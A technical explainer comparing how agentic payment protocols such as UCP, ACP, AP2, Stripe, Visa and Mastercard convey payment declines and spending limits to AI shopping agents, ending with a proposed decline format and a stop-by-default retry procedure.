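UCP also covers purchases without a buyer at the screen. Its documentation lists fully autonomous agents among its supported uses, and Universal Commerce Protocol describes the AP2 extension as authorisation for "autonomous commerce". AP2's documentation includes sample code for an agent that makes a card payment with no human present.

When the buyer is away, an error written for them goes to a language model instead. The model can follow "try a different payment method" as easily as a person can, but it may have no record that the buyer's other card is only for groceries. UCP's core text has no separate severity for a decline that arrives while the buyer is away. The AP2 extension adds errors for mandates, but these cover what the user authorised, not why a bank declined the card.

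Handoff also becomes slower. Somebody has to notify the user, and the user has to open the link before it expires. A UCP checkout lasts six hours unless the shop sets its own expiry time. Suppose an agent opens a checkout just before 09:00, the payment is declined at 09:00, and the user reads the agent's message at 16:00. The checkout would have expired at about 15:00, so the agent would have to create another, perhaps at a different price.

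For an unattended purchase, the agent should therefore treat a payment error marked `recoverable` as one for the user to resolve, unless the user has already approved a fallback. Neither protocol requires this, but it fits Google's definition better than letting the agent choose another card.

### How implementers read "unrecoverable"

Companies that build on UCP don't agree on what `unrecoverable` means. Under the core specification, the platform should retry with a new checkout or new inputs, or hand off. Google contrasts it with an error that the buyer can correct, which makes it sound final. Finqu, the shop platform, gives the clearest instruction, and it differs from the core specification. Finqu says that an agent that receives `unrecoverable` should stop and report the error.

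Finqu has kept this reading through at least two versions of the protocol. Its *Responses & Errors*, which covers the April 2026 version, and its current page for the August version both tell agents to stop and report the error, even though, according to Search Engine Journal's *UCP Releases Spec Update With Schema Changes*, the August release made changes that break some older software. The August page also lists `requires_buyer_review`, which the April page left out.

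The difference matters most when the shop and the agent follow different readings.

| Shop's meaning | Agent's reading | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and report, as at Finqu | Core specification | The agent may open a new checkout and try card B |
| No checkout exists, as in the core specification | Stop and report | The agent reports to the user, although another grinder was available |

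The first mistake can cause a charge that nobody approved, while the second delays the user by a few minutes. Finqu's reading is therefore the safer default for payment errors. It is less suitable for stock errors, where choosing another product is often what the user wanted.

Finqu also interprets `recoverable` more loosely than the core specification, which recommends a retry after an update. Finqu tells agents to "retry or adjust the request" and uses the value for rate limits, where the agent only has to wait. If a payment decline had the same severity, an agent could follow Finqu's wording and immediately send the same charge again.

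### One suspected-fraud decline in both protocols

Suppose that card A is a Visa card and its issuer declines the $139 grinder with code 59, suspected fraud. The user is away, card B is in the wallet, and the shop knows the reason for the decline. Through ACP's December reference, the shop could send this message:

```json
{
  "type": "error",
  "code": "payment_declined",
  "content_type": "plain",
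  "content": "Your card was declined."
}
```

A shop that uses UCP with Google's codes could send this one:

```json
{
  "type": "error",
  "code": "payment_declined",
  "severity": "recoverable",
  "path": "$.payment.instruments[0]",
  "content": "Card declined. Use another card or call your bank."
}
```

The following table compares what the agent can learn from them.

| Question | ACP | UCP with Google's codes |
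|---|---|---|
| Who refused? | Unclear | The issuer or bank |
| Why? | Unclear | Unclear; funds, fraud and card problems share the code |
| What should happen next? | Unclear | Change something and retry |
| Who should act? | Unclear | The platform, according to the severity; the user, if somebody has to call the bank |
| What does the refusal cover? | Unclear | Card A |

The UCP message contains more information, but it is also more likely to lead the agent to try card B. In the July draft, the example algorithm looks up the field in the error's path and tries to fix it. Here that field is the payment method, so the obvious fix is to replace it. The agent submits card B, that card's bank approves the charge, and the grinder arrives. The user may not find out that card A's bank suspected a thief was using the card.

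The ACP message is consistent with retrying card A, using card B or contacting the user, so the agent has to guess.

The shop could send a more useful error in either protocol. In ACP, it could use `requires_3ds` if the issuer would accept a 3-D Secure confirmation. In UCP, it could return `requires_escalation` with a `requires_buyer_review` error, a link to the checkout and a request to confirm the purchase with the issuer. The user could then clear the suspicion and pay with card A. But the shop can only do this if it knows that the issuer suspects fraud. If the issuer sent only a generic 05, the shop would have no reason to choose either message.

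## Signed mandates and spending limits as grounds for refusal

When an issuer refuses a payment under its own policy, the agent and the user usually can't see the policy, so they can't check whether the refusal was right. A refusal based on a spending limit the user signed in advance is easier to check. If the user allowed $150 and the order costs $158, anyone with both numbers can see that the order is $8 over the limit.

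AP2, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard all let a purchase carry limits, but they differ in who checks them and in what the agent learns when a purchase breaks one. The party that checks the limits knows which one the order broke, so it could tell the agent whether to look for a lower price, another shop or another card.

### Open and closed mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* defines a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. Either can be open or closed. A closed mandate authorises a specific checkout. An open mandate, which doesn't refer to a checkout yet, contains constraints such as a maximum amount, along with a public key that identifies the agent allowed to use it.

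A user who is present sees the final checkout and signs the closed mandates directly. If the user is away, the process has four steps:

1. The agent drafts the open mandates, and the user approves them in advance on a trusted screen that doesn't rely on a language model.
2. The agent finds a grinder, and the shop sends back the checkout with the shop's signature.
3. The agent signs closed mandates for that checkout with its own key.
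4. The agent sends the open and closed mandates together to the parties that have to verify them.

The closed payment mandate includes a hash, a short value calculated from the contents of the signed checkout. If the total changes, the hash no longer matches, so the agent can't use a mandate for a $139 checkout to pay for a $158 one.

AP2 recommends giving open mandates the shortest lifetime that lets the agent finish its task, and its sample mandates last one hour. This could conflict with the card networks' waiting times for retries. Mastercard's shortest wait is an hour, so an agent with a one-hour mandate would need a new signature from the user before retrying.

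### Eight payment constraints

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines eight constraints that a user can put in an open payment mandate.

| Constraint | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|
| Amount range | The payment is in the right currency and within the minimum and maximum |
| Budget | This payment and all earlier ones under the mandate stay within a total |
| Allowed payees | The shop is on the user's list |
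| Allowed payment instruments | The card or other payment method is on the user's list |
| Agent recurrence | Enough time has passed since the last use, and the agent hasn't used the mandate too often |
| Execution date | The payment date is within a set period |
| Reference | The payment belongs to the checkout mandate that the user linked to it |
| Allowed payment initiation providers | The company that starts the payment is on the user's list |

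The list of payment instruments could keep the agent from switching to card B. If the user lists only card A, the wallet must refuse card B at every shop, even if a shop's error message suggests another card. But the list is optional, and a user who signs only a $150 maximum hasn't restricted the agent to card A.

The amount range applies to each payment, while the budget applies to their total. In AP2, the budget is meant for mandates that the agent can use repeatedly.

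The rules for repeated use don't fully account for failed payments. The verifier checks recurrence by measuring the time since the agent last presented the mandate, whether or not that payment succeeded. Read literally, this rule would stop an agent from retrying a monthly payment until the next month, even if it failed because of a fixable error. The verifier checks the budget by adding each approved amount to a running total, and AP2 has no rule for subtracting an amount if the bank then declines the charge. A declined payment could therefore use up most of the budget, as it can with a Basis Theory allowance.

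The documentation also has an inconsistency that could cause wrong refusals. It defines the amount range's maximum as a whole number of cents, and one example uses `20000` for $200, but another uses `100.50`. If a developer followed the second example and wrote a $150 limit as `150.00`, a wallet that interprets the number as cents would set the limit at $1.50 and refuse every grinder.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* requires a verifier to treat any constraint it doesn't recognise as failed. Under the problem details format for HTTP errors, software instead ignores fields it doesn't recognise. The stricter rule makes sense for spending limits, because ignoring an unknown limit could let an agent spend money the user never approved. But it also means a new type of constraint will block valid purchases until wallets support it.

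### The receipt and its four error codes

The $150 limit is in the payment mandate, which the wallet checks. The shop checks the checkout mandate, which doesn't contain the limit, so it may accept a $158 order that the wallet has to refuse.

The signed receipt that the verifier returns, whether it accepts or rejects the mandate, has a `reference` field with a hash of the closed mandate. A receipt for a rejection must also have an `error` field with a code, and it may have an `error_description` for people to read. AP2 lists four codes:

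| Code | Meaning | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| `invalid_credential` | The mandate failed verification | Nothing; the error is terminal |
| `invalid_mandate` | The mandate doesn't approve the requested action | Nothing; the error is terminal |
| `unresolved_constraint` | The verifier doesn't know a constraint, or can't confirm that the purchase meets it | Ask the user to approve the purchase directly, or use a checkout without an agent |
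| `mandates_not_supported` | The verifier doesn't accept mandates for this action | Use a checkout without an agent |

For a $158 order with a $150 limit, `invalid_mandate` fits best. But a developer might choose `unresolved_constraint`, since the wallet can't confirm that the order meets the limit. The choice matters because AP2 suggests asking the user only after `unresolved_constraint`, although a user might gladly approve the extra $8.

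AP2 also doesn't specify whether a "terminal" error ends this attempt, the mandate or the whole purchase. Ending the purchase would make little sense here, because a $145 grinder would satisfy the same mandate.

None of the codes shows which constraint failed, and the receipt has no field for it. The wallet could easily supply this, since every constraint has a type, such as `payment.amount_range`. AP2 allows extra fields in a receipt, so a wallet could add one called `failed_constraint`, but an agent built for other wallets might not look for it. Naming the limit could help someone find it by probing, though the agent already has it in its copy of the mandate.

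For the same reason, the agent's software can also compare the total with the limit. Well-designed software would do this before sending a request, so it would never request $158 from the wallet. The wallet's check is still necessary because the agent may be faulty or compromised.

Software also has to handle two receipt formats. The general format has a `result` field with the values `success` and `error`. In the AP2 payment receipt, the field is named `status` and its values are capitalised. The AP2 receipt also requires a payment ID, even when the wallet refuses before any payment exists.

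The receipt identifies exactly what the wallet refused, because the hash refers to one closed mandate with one checkout, shop, amount and payment method. The wallet's signature also gives the agent proof of the refusal to show the user.

### When a rejection permits another attempt

AP2 forbids an agent from presenting another open mandate until the agent has received a rejection receipt for the previous one. The rule is meant to stop an agent from approving several checkouts with the same open mandate.

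Suppose two shops sell the grinder for $139. Without the rule, the agent could send both orders at once, each would pass the $150 check, and the user would pay $278. Under the rule, the agent has to wait for the first shop's answer. If the shop accepts, the agent keeps the receipt and narrows what it may still do under the open mandate, often to nothing. If it rejects the order, the agent may try the second shop.

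A rejection therefore allows the agent to try again. AP2 doesn't limit the number of rejections, so an agent could try ten shops in a row as long as each order failed before the next one began. This is fairly harmless when every order is over the limit, because the wallet refuses before any charge reaches a bank. But the same rule applies whatever the reason for rejection, so the agent can try again after a mandate is rejected for a bad signature, just as it can after an order is rejected for being $8 too expensive.

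It is less clear what happens when the wallet accepts the mandate but the bank declines the charge. The processor must return a payment receipt once it has accepted or rejected the mandate, and the bank's decision concerns only the charge. On a strict reading, the agent therefore has no rejection receipt and can't present the mandate again, even if the bank's computers were only down for a minute. But the receipt's `status` field describes the payment, so a processor could report the decline as an error. The agent might then treat a decline for suspected fraud as permission to try card B, if the mandate allows that card. None of the four listed error codes would identify the bank's reason, because they all concern mandates.

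If the receipt gets lost, the agent must not present another open mandate. This protects the user from buying two grinders, but the purchase stalls until the agent finds out what happened.

The rule also conflicts with recurring payments. A user might authorise 12 monthly payments under one mandate, but after the first payment succeeds, the agent has no rejection receipt, so the rule, taken literally, prevents the second. This is presumably unintended, since AP2 has a constraint specifically for repeated use.

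### UCP's seven mandate errors

When an agent uses AP2 through UCP, the shop can return seven additional error codes. The August 2026 version of UCP's *AP2 Mandates Extension* defines them but doesn't specify who should fix each problem. The last column of the table lists who probably should when the purchase is made under limits signed in advance.

| Code | Meaning | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
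| `mandate_required` | The order has no checkout mandate | The agent, if it has one; otherwise the user |
| `mandate_scope_mismatch` | The mandate belongs to a different checkout | The agent, by signing a closed mandate for the current checkout |
| `mandate_invalid_signature` | The shop can't verify the signature | The agent, if its own signature is faulty; the user, if theirs is |
| `mandate_expired` | The mandate has expired | The agent, if only the closed mandate has expired; otherwise the user |
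| `agent_missing_key` | The agent's platform hasn't published a valid key | The platform's developer |
| `merchant_authorization_missing` | The checkout lacks the shop's signature | The shop |
| `merchant_authorization_invalid` | The shop's signature fails verification | Usually the shop |

The agent can normally fix the first two problems alone. Whether it can fix the next two depends on whose signature is involved, which the error code doesn't show. The agent will often need the user's help when a mandate has expired, because it can't extend an open mandate. It also needs the user's approval to fix a scope mismatch if the user was present and signed the closed mandate directly.

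Neither the agent nor the user can usually do much about the last three codes. The agent could fetch the checkout once more in case its copy was damaged, but if the error persists, it should report that the shop or the platform has a technical problem. Asking the user to sign again would not help. UCP's four severities don't fit this case well because none of them means that the shop or the developer has to act.

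One cause of signature errors is an inconsistency in AP2. According to UCP, one part of AP2 v0.2 permits only certain types of signature, while another permits any type if the signed data is unpredictable enough. If a shop follows the second rule, software that follows the first could refuse its signature.

None of the seven codes means that an order exceeds a spending limit. `mandate_scope_mismatch` covers only a mandate for the wrong checkout. The shop verifies the checkout mandate and passes the payment mandate to its processor inside the payment token. If the processor finds that the payment exceeds the limit, the shop has to use a more general code such as `payment_failed`. The agent may then try another card, even though the same limit applies to that card.

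UCP also restricts what the agent can do after an AP2 error. Once the shop and the platform have agreed to use AP2, neither may go back to an ordinary checkout in that session. But for two of its four error codes, AP2 suggests a checkout without an agent. Having the user approve directly would satisfy both protocols, since the user would sign a closed mandate. An ordinary checkout would probably require a new session.

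### Stripe's Shared Payment Tokens

A Shared Payment Token lets a shop charge a payment method stored in the agent's Stripe account without seeing the card number. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, each token is restricted to a particular seller and currency, has a maximum amount, and expires at a set time.

The agent sets these limits. Stripe tells it to set the maximum to the transaction's total, so a $158 order would get a $158 token. The shop can't charge more than that, but the agent can still agree to more than the user allowed. To enforce the user's $150 limit, the agent's developer has to check the total before creating the token.

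According to the billing company Lago, Stripe rejects a payment if the token has expired or reached its maximum. Stripe's public documents don't specify which error the shop receives. Stripe's *Error codes* has no code for exceeding a token's limit. The closest is `amount_too_large`, whose description doesn't mention tokens. Stripe's *Class GrantedToken.UsageLimits* defines the maximum as the amount that a shop can capture, or collect, so it is unclear whether Stripe refuses a larger charge when the shop asks the bank for approval or only when it collects the money.

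The agent learns even less, because the events listed in Stripe's guide tell it when a shop uses a token and when a token stops working, but not when a charge is refused. If the kitchen shop tried to charge $158 to a token with a $139 limit, the agent would have to learn of the refusal from the shop.

A token that stops working comes with a reason. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Granted Token object*, which describes the shop's view, lists `consumed`, `expired`, `resolved` and `revoked`. `consumed` means that payments have used up the allowed amount, which isn't the same as a single charge being too large. Stripe's *The Shared Payment Issued Token object*, which describes the agent's view, includes the status `requires_action`, which means that the customer has to do something before anyone can use the token. The agent can tell from this status that it should involve the user, but the status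 doesn't concern an exceeded limit.

When a token fails, the billing company Orb doesn't charge the customer's default payment method instead, because that would get around the token's limits. If the token has only run out temporarily, Orb suggests raising the maximum or asking the user to do so. An agent that followed the same rule wouldn't try card B after a token for card A reached its limit.

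### Visa's purchase instructions

In Visa Intelligent Commerce, the agent registers a purchase instruction before it requests a payment credential. The instruction contains individual permissions, which Visa's *Intelligent Commerce Developer Guide* (2025) calls "mandates", though they are not AP2 mandates. Each mandate must have a description, an expiry time and a `declineThreshold` (an amount and a currency). A mandate can also include a quantity and a preferred merchant.

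The user confirms their identity before the agent registers the instruction. When the agent later requests the card credential, it must include the merchant and the order total, and it can list shipping separately. Visa therefore receives both the $150 threshold and the $158 total.

The name `declineThreshold` suggests that Visa refuses payments above that amount, but the guide doesn't specify who compares the payment with the threshold. Its sample replies show only successful requests. A developer can't tell from the guide whether Visa would withhold the credential for the $158 grinder or leave the refusal to the issuer, or what error the agent would receive.

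According to the guide, the agent can change the limit by sending an update with a new threshold and the same kind of identity verification data as in the original instruction. This suggests that the user has to confirm a higher limit. In the guide's standard workflow, the user also chooses the product and the card before the agent requests the credential, so the guide gives little help with purchases made while the user is away.

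### Mastercard's registered intents

Mastercard Agent Pay also has the agent register the user's instructions, which Mastercard calls an intent. Mastercard's *Level 3 Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, describes an intent as one or more orders. Each order specifies a merchant, the items, an expiry time, the delivery details and a total that includes shipping and tax. Mastercard registers the intent and returns it to the agent with a payment token.

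The merchant checks the order against the intent. It must reject the order if the total exceeds `orderTotalAmount` or if the order is meant for a different merchant. Other differences, such as the wrong items, too many items or a new delivery address, only require a review.

If a check fails, Mastercard lets the merchant reject the order with an error that identifies the failure, ask the agent for more information, or require the agent to get the user's confirmation. The last option is for deferred orders, which the user authorised in advance. Mastercard's is the only one of the four systems whose guide tells merchants both to identify the failed check and to consider involving the user.

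However, the guide doesn't define standard error codes. A sample interface, which Mastercard calls conceptual, returns the failures as a list of text strings. One shop might write "total too high" and another "intent limit exceeded" for the same failure, so an agent would have to interpret the wording.

The name `orderTotalAmount` could also cause mistakes, because Mastercard defines it as the order's total, not the user's limit. An agent that registered the expected price of $139 would have a $145 order rejected, even though the user allowed $150. The agent can avoid this by registering the full $150.

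Verifiable Intent, which Mastercard and Google released in March 2026, adds signatures that let merchants and issuers check that nobody has changed the user's instructions. According to the project's own description, reproduced in the software directory Ecosyste.ms, software enforces the amount, payee and merchant at purchase. Details such as brand and colour are only informational. A user who asked for a black grinder for at most $150 would be protected from paying $158, but probably not from receiving a white grinder.

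When Mastercard published the framework, it had not yet released its specifications for using the framework with Agent Pay. It remains unclear how an agent would learn of a failed check in Agent Pay.

### Four systems and an intermediary

Basis Theory works through Visa, Mastercard and Stripe but returns a much clearer error when an agent requests more than the user's remaining allowance. It sends `ALLOWANCE_AMOUNT_EXCEEDED` before requesting a credential and leaves the allowance unchanged. It has separate codes for expired and cancelled allowances. It is therefore practical to name the failed limit even when the underlying card programme doesn't.

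| System | Who sets the limit | Who enforces it | What the agent learns if the total is too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The user signs it | The wallet first, then others who verify the payment mandate | A signed error code that doesn't name the limit |
| Stripe's tokens | The agent | Stripe | No listed event; the shop has to tell the agent |
| Visa Intelligent Commerce | The agent registers it for the user | Not specified | Not specified |
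| Mastercard Agent Pay | The agent registers it for the user | The merchant | The specific failure, in the merchant's own words |
| Basis Theory | The user | Basis Theory | A code that names the exceeded allowance |

These differences may shrink. The FIDO Alliance is basing its specifications for agent payments on contributions from Google and Mastercard, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair the working group. A shared code for an exceeded limit would be a small addition to those specifications.

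### The $158 grinder under AP2

Suppose the user has signed a $150 limit and allowed only card A. The grinder costs $139, but the kitchen shop charges $19 for shipping, so the total is $158. The open payment mandate contains these constraints, with the amount in cents:

```json
[
  {
    "type": "payment.amount_range",
    "currency": "USD",
    "max": 15000
  },
  {
    "type": "payment.allowed_payment_instruments",
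    "allowed": [
      { "id": "card-a", "type": "card", "description": "Card A" }
    ]
  }
]
```

The shop signs the $158 checkout and sends it to the agent. The agent signs a closed payment mandate for 15800 cents and presents both mandates to the wallet. The wallet verifies the signatures, then checks each constraint. Card A is on the list, but 15800 is more than 15000, so the wallet refuses to release a credential. It could return this receipt, shown here without its signature:

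```json
{
  "status": "Error",
  "iss": "https://wallet.example",
  "iat": 1796461200,
  "reference": "pX4nQ...",
  "error": "invalid_mandate",
  "error_description": "$158.00 exceeds the signed limit of $150.00.",
  "payment_id": "attempt-8841-1"
}
```

The shop has not charged the card and the bank knows nothing about the order, so the refusal doesn't count towards the card networks' retry limits. The agent now has a rejection receipt and may try again, but only some attempts can succeed:

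- It can choose cheaper shipping or another grinder, as long as the total is at most $150 and the checkout mandate allows the item.
- It can ask the user to approve the $158 checkout directly, which produces a closed mandate signed by the user.
- It can ask the user to sign a new open mandate with a higher limit.
- It can't use card B, because the $150 limit applies to every card and card B isn't on the list.

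The sentence in `error_description` makes this receipt useful. Without it, the agent would have only `invalid_mandate`, and its software would need to compare the total with the limit to find out what went wrong.

The case gets harder if the shop adds the shipping cost after the wallet has accepted a $139 mandate and released a credential. The shop then finds that the mandate doesn't match the new total and probably returns `mandate_scope_mismatch`. The agent can sign a new mandate for $158, but the wallet will refuse it. It is also unclear whether the agent may present the payment mandate again, since the wallet accepted it but the shop rejected the checkout mandate.

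### The same order under Mastercard Agent Pay

With Mastercard Agent Pay, the agent registers the intent before checkout, listing the kitchen shop as the merchant and $150 as `orderTotalAmount`. Mastercard returns an intent ID and a token for card A. The agent then sends the order, the intent and the token to the shop.

The shop verifies the intent's signature and checks that the intent is active, hasn't expired and refers to this shop. All of this succeeds. It then compares the $158 total with the registered $150 and has to reject the order. A shop that used Mastercard's conceptual interface could return this reply:

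```json
{
  "order_id": "order-8841",
  "status": "requires_action",
  "total": 158.00,
  "currency": "USD",
  "intent_validation": {
    "intentId": "intent-8841",
    "validated": false,
    "validation_errors": [
      "Total of 158.00 exceeds orderTotalAmount of 150.00"
    ]
  }
}
```

The user authorised this order in advance, so the shop can require the agent to get confirmation before it continues. `requires_action` is a reasonable status for that, but Mastercard doesn't specify which status to use for each kind of failure, and another shop might return `failed` for the same order. The field also doesn't show who has to act, so the agent could look for cheaper shipping, which would be fine, or register a new intent for $158, which would exceed what the user allowed.

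Under AP2, the agent never received a credential for the $158 order. Here the agent already has a token when the shop refuses, so enforcement depends heavily on the shop performing the check. The shop would earn money from the sale, and a shop that hasn't built the check would submit the charge. Mastercard's guide says that issuers can also compare a transaction with the registered intent, but it doesn't specify whether they must, or whether Mastercard itself would block the payment. If the issuer refused, the agent would probably get a general policy code with no reference to the $150 limit.

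## What a decline message should tell an agent

No current system gives an agent everything it needs after a decline. Eight fields would be enough for the grinder purchase. Each has at least a partial precedent in published documentation, but the combination is a new proposal that no payment company or standards body has adopted.

| Field | Contents |
|---|---|
| `refused_by` | The party that refused: wallet, merchant, processor, network or issuer |
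| `reason` | Temporary fault, lack of funds, wrong data, policy, suspected fraud or `withheld` |
| `permitted_actions` | One or more of `retry`, `fallback`, `change` and `check`, or `stop` alone |
| `scope` | What the refusal covers: this request, credential, amount, merchant or the whole purchase |
| `retry_not_before` | The earliest time for another attempt |
| `attempts_left` | How many more attempts at this purchase the sender will accept |
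| `action_by` | Who has to act next: agent, user, wallet provider, merchant or issuer |
| `purchase_id` | An identifier that stays the same for every attempt at the purchase |

`change` lets the agent correct the payment data or choose something else, such as cheaper delivery. `check` means the payment may have succeeded, so the agent has to find out whether it did before doing anything else. `stop` means the agent must not try to pay with any card at any shop until the user has replied to its report.

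### What goes wrong without each field

An agent that learns only that a payment exceeded a limit can't tell whose limit it was. The wallet may have enforced the user's $150 limit, or card A's issuer may have enforced its own. Stripe's decline code for the issuer's case, `card_velocity_exceeded`, means the customer has exceeded the card's balance, credit limit or transaction limit. Switching to card B might avoid the issuer's limit but not the wallet's, so the agent needs the `refused_by` field to tell which limit applied. Shopify's *New rejection reason codes in Payments Apps API* describes a similar field called `source`. Its value is `NETWORK` if the network or issuer rejected the payment and `PROVIDER` if the payment provider did.

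The user needs `reason` more than the agent does. If the agent can only report that card A failed, a user with $90 in the account won't know that adding money would help.

`permitted_actions` is separate from the reason because the reason alone doesn't determine what the agent may do. Stripe's *Enable agents to spend*, the guide to a wallet in which the user approves each purchase, makes the same separation. The wallet's errors have a `type`, which describes what the customer needs to do, and a `resolution`, which describes how the agent should proceed. Stripe tells developers to base the agent's next step on `resolution`, because the same problem can appear under different types.

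Without `scope`, an agent whose card has been reported stolen might try the same card at another shop. Basis Theory makes the scope clear for `CARD_REJECTED`, an error for a card that the network refuses to register. It advises using a different card because the network will refuse the same one again.

Each party should be able to set only a scope it has authority over. A shop can refuse its own orders and an issuer can refuse its own card, but only the user's wallet should be able to rule out the whole purchase. Otherwise the kitchen shop could use `scope` to keep the agent away from a cheaper competitor. A dishonest shop could still send `stop` and cause a delay, but the user would see the report and could send the agent to the competitor.

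A waiting time in seconds can mislead an agent that receives the message late. If the bank declines at 14:00 and advises waiting an hour, an agent that comes back online at 14:40 should wait 20 minutes, not 60. *Problem Details for Asynchronous Job Failures* (Ratnawat, 2026) has the client subtract the delay from the waiting time. A fixed time in `retry_not_before` avoids the calculation.

An agent that restarts halfway through a purchase may lose count of its attempts, and it can't see retries the shop's processor makes. The shop can count both and report how many attempts remain in `attempts_left`. Stripe's wallet already tracks spending similarly, giving the agent `limit`, `used` and `remaining` amounts for daily and 30-day periods.

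Without `action_by`, an agent may ask the wrong person for help. For example, if the shop didn't sign the checkout, the user's approval won't fix the problem. OneCLI, which makes a gateway that controls agents' access to other services, often identifies who can lift a block. Its documentation distinguishes rules that can be changed on an agent's own pages from rules that only an organisation's administrator can change.

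`purchase_id` also matters after an order goes through. Suppose the user wanted two $139 grinders from the same shop, one for home and one as a gift. If the shop's fraud filter cancels one of the orders an hour later, the agent needs the identifier to report which one was canceled.

### Published proposals

Several companies and engineers have published error formats for agents in 2026, mostly for web services in general. In March, Cloudflare, whose network sits between many websites and their visitors, began returning structured errors to agents that request them. The fields include `retryable`, `retry_after` and `owner_action_required`, which tells the agent that the website's owner has to fix something. In April, Cloudflare (2026) extended the format to server errors and added information about who is at fault.

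Ratnawat's IETF draft, which covers jobs that finish after the original request has ended, includes `retryable` and `retryAfter` fields and a way to identify the stage at which a job failed. Another IETF draft, *Design Considerations and Profile for HTTP APIs Consumed by AI Agents* (Gaikwad, 2026), recommends putting `retryable` in the response body so that agents don't have to infer from the status code whether to retry. Gaikwad argues that models follow sentences such as "try again later" inconsistently, while software can act on a field directly.

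| Information | Cloudflare | Ratnawat | Gaikwad | Stripe's agent wallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who refused | Partly | Partly, through the stage | No | Only if the issuer did |
| Reason | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Permitted action | Retry or not | Retry or not | Retry or not, and which fields to correct | Continue the request or create a new one |
| Scope | No | No | No | The current spend request |
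| Earliest retry | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attempts left | No | No | No | No |
| Who must act | Whether the site owner must | No | No | Usually the customer |
| Purchase identifier | No | A job identifier | No | One per spend request |

The three general formats don't distinguish retrying the same card from falling back to another, since most web requests don't involve a second card. `retryable: false` rules out sending the same request again, but an agent could switch to another card and reasonably treat that as a new request.

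Stripe's wallet comes closest to a complete design. If the issuer wants a 3-D Secure check, the agent sends the user to a link, and the same spend request continues after the check. If the charge exceeds the approved amount, the agent creates a new request for the correct total. If the user denies a request, the agent must tell the user and must not retry without creating a new request.

Stripe uses a single action type, `select_payment_method`, for a declined payment method, and tells the agent to ask the customer to pick another. That advice suits a decline for insufficient funds better than one for suspected fraud. The new card also needs a new spend request with its own identifier, so neither Stripe nor the agent can use that identifier alone to count attempts across cards.

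Under the Machine Payments Protocol, a 403 response, unlike a 402, comes without new payment terms, and the agent has to infer from their absence that it shouldn't pay again.

### A short JSON form

If card A's issuer suspects fraud, the kitchen shop could send this object:

```json
{
  "decline": {
    "refused_by": "issuer",
    "reason": "withheld",
    "permitted_actions": ["stop"],
    "scope": "credential",
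    "retry_not_before": null,
    "attempts_left": 2,
    "action_by": "user",
    "purchase_id": "grinder-8841"
  }
}
```

The agent can use the two remaining attempts only after the user has dealt with the problem. `scope` shows that the refusal covers only card A, which helps the user choose what to do next. The agent still may not try card B, because `stop` applies to the whole purchase until the user replies.

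The object could go inside a problem details response or an error message in ACP or UCP, if those protocols allowed it. Older agents would ignore it, so a shop should also send the closest existing signal. In UCP, that would be an error with the severity `requires_buyer_review`.

### A decision procedure that stops by default

An agent's software could process the reply as follows:

1. If no answer arrived, or the message permits `check`, look up the checkout. If the shop is still processing it, wait. If the order hasn't gone through, resend the same request with its original idempotency key. If the outcome remains unclear, stop and report that the payment may have succeeded.
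2. If `permitted_actions` is missing or contains an unfamiliar value, stop and report.
3. If the message contains `stop`, if no attempts are left, or if someone other than the agent has to act, stop and report.
4. If the message permits `change` and the user's instructions leave room for one, make the change and try again.
5. If it permits `retry` and the wait ends before the user's deadline, wait and try the same card.
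6. If it permits `fallback`, use another card only if the user has approved that card for this purchase and the refusal doesn't cover it.
7. In all other cases, stop and report.

Each new attempt in steps 4 to 6 needs a new idempotency key but keeps the same purchase identifier. The shop's message can remove options but never add to what the user has allowed. The agent can't use card B if the user never mentioned it, even if the message permits a fallback.

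Ratnawat also says the client should assume it can't retry if `retryable` is missing. Cloudflare's sample program does the same when an error is neither retryable nor something for the website's owner to fix. By contrast, LoyaltyPlant's *Message & Error Codes* describes a tool that converts any unrecognised processor code to `GATEWAY_ERROR`. An agent could mistake that for a technical fault and retry even if the original code prohibits retries.

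Visa has added several codes since 2025, so an agent that stopped at every unfamiliar code would be annoying. If the message gives the reason and the permitted action in separate fields, an unfamiliar `reason` does no harm as long as the agent recognises the action. The agent should treat an unfamiliar `scope` as covering the whole purchase, and stop.

The agent should also keep its own limit on attempts, because a faulty shop could send `attempts_left: 1000`. Ratnawat requires clients to set a maximum, such as five, and to wait a minimum time between attempts regardless of what the server sends.

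### Five outcomes for the coffee grinder

The table applies the procedure to card A and card B. In the original errand, the user approved only card A, so the agent can't use card B in any of these cases without asking them.

| What happened | Retry with card A | Fallback to card B | What the agent reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer unreachable | Yes, after the wait and while attempts remain | Only if the user has approved card B and retries fail | Nothing urgent if a retry works; otherwise, that the shop couldn't reach card A's bank |
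| Insufficient funds | Only if the stated wait ends before the user's deadline | Only if the user has approved card B | That card A lacks funds, and that the user can add money or approve another card |
| $158 total above the signed $150 limit | No | No, because the limit covers every card | The total, the limit and the $8 difference, if the agent can't find a cheaper option |
| Suspected fraud | Not until the user has confirmed the purchase with the issuer | Not until the user has replied | That card A's issuer declined the payment and the user should contact it |
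| Timeout with no answer | No new attempt; resend only the original request with its original key | No | If the outcome stays unclear, that the payment may have gone through |

Priority Commerce's *Handling Declines* recommends retrying after a short delay when the issuer is unreachable. Only one party should retry, so if the shop's processor is already retrying the charge, the shop should send `check` so that the agent waits for the result.

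A timeout differs from a decline because nobody has refused the payment. American Express' *Transaction Errors* uses `PENDING` and `UNKNOWN` for unresolved payments and `FAILURE` for declined or unprocessed ones. If a shop reported `UNKNOWN` as an ordinary decline, an agent with permission to use card B could buy a second grinder with it.

When a card is declined for insufficient funds, the right response depends on the user's deadline. A four-day wait won't work if the agent's mandate expires in an hour, but it might suit a user who isn't in a hurry and would rather keep the purchase on card A.

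### What to tell the user

The agent should first tell the user whether the payment may have gone through. It should then identify the item, shop, amount and card, and explain who refused the payment and what the user can do. It should also say how many times it tried to pay and whether it tried another card, so that the user can make sense of any alerts from the bank.

After the suspected-fraud decline, the agent could write:

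> I couldn't buy the $139 coffee grinder. Card A's bank declined the payment, so you haven't paid for it. I don't know why the bank declined it. You could check your banking app or call the number on the card. I made one attempt and haven't tried another card. The shop will hold the checkout until 15:00.

The agent shouldn't guess why a payment was declined. If it wrongly guesses "insufficient funds", the user might move money into an account that a thief is using. The user should contact the bank through the bank's app or the number on the card, because a dishonest shop could put a link to a fake bank page in its error message.

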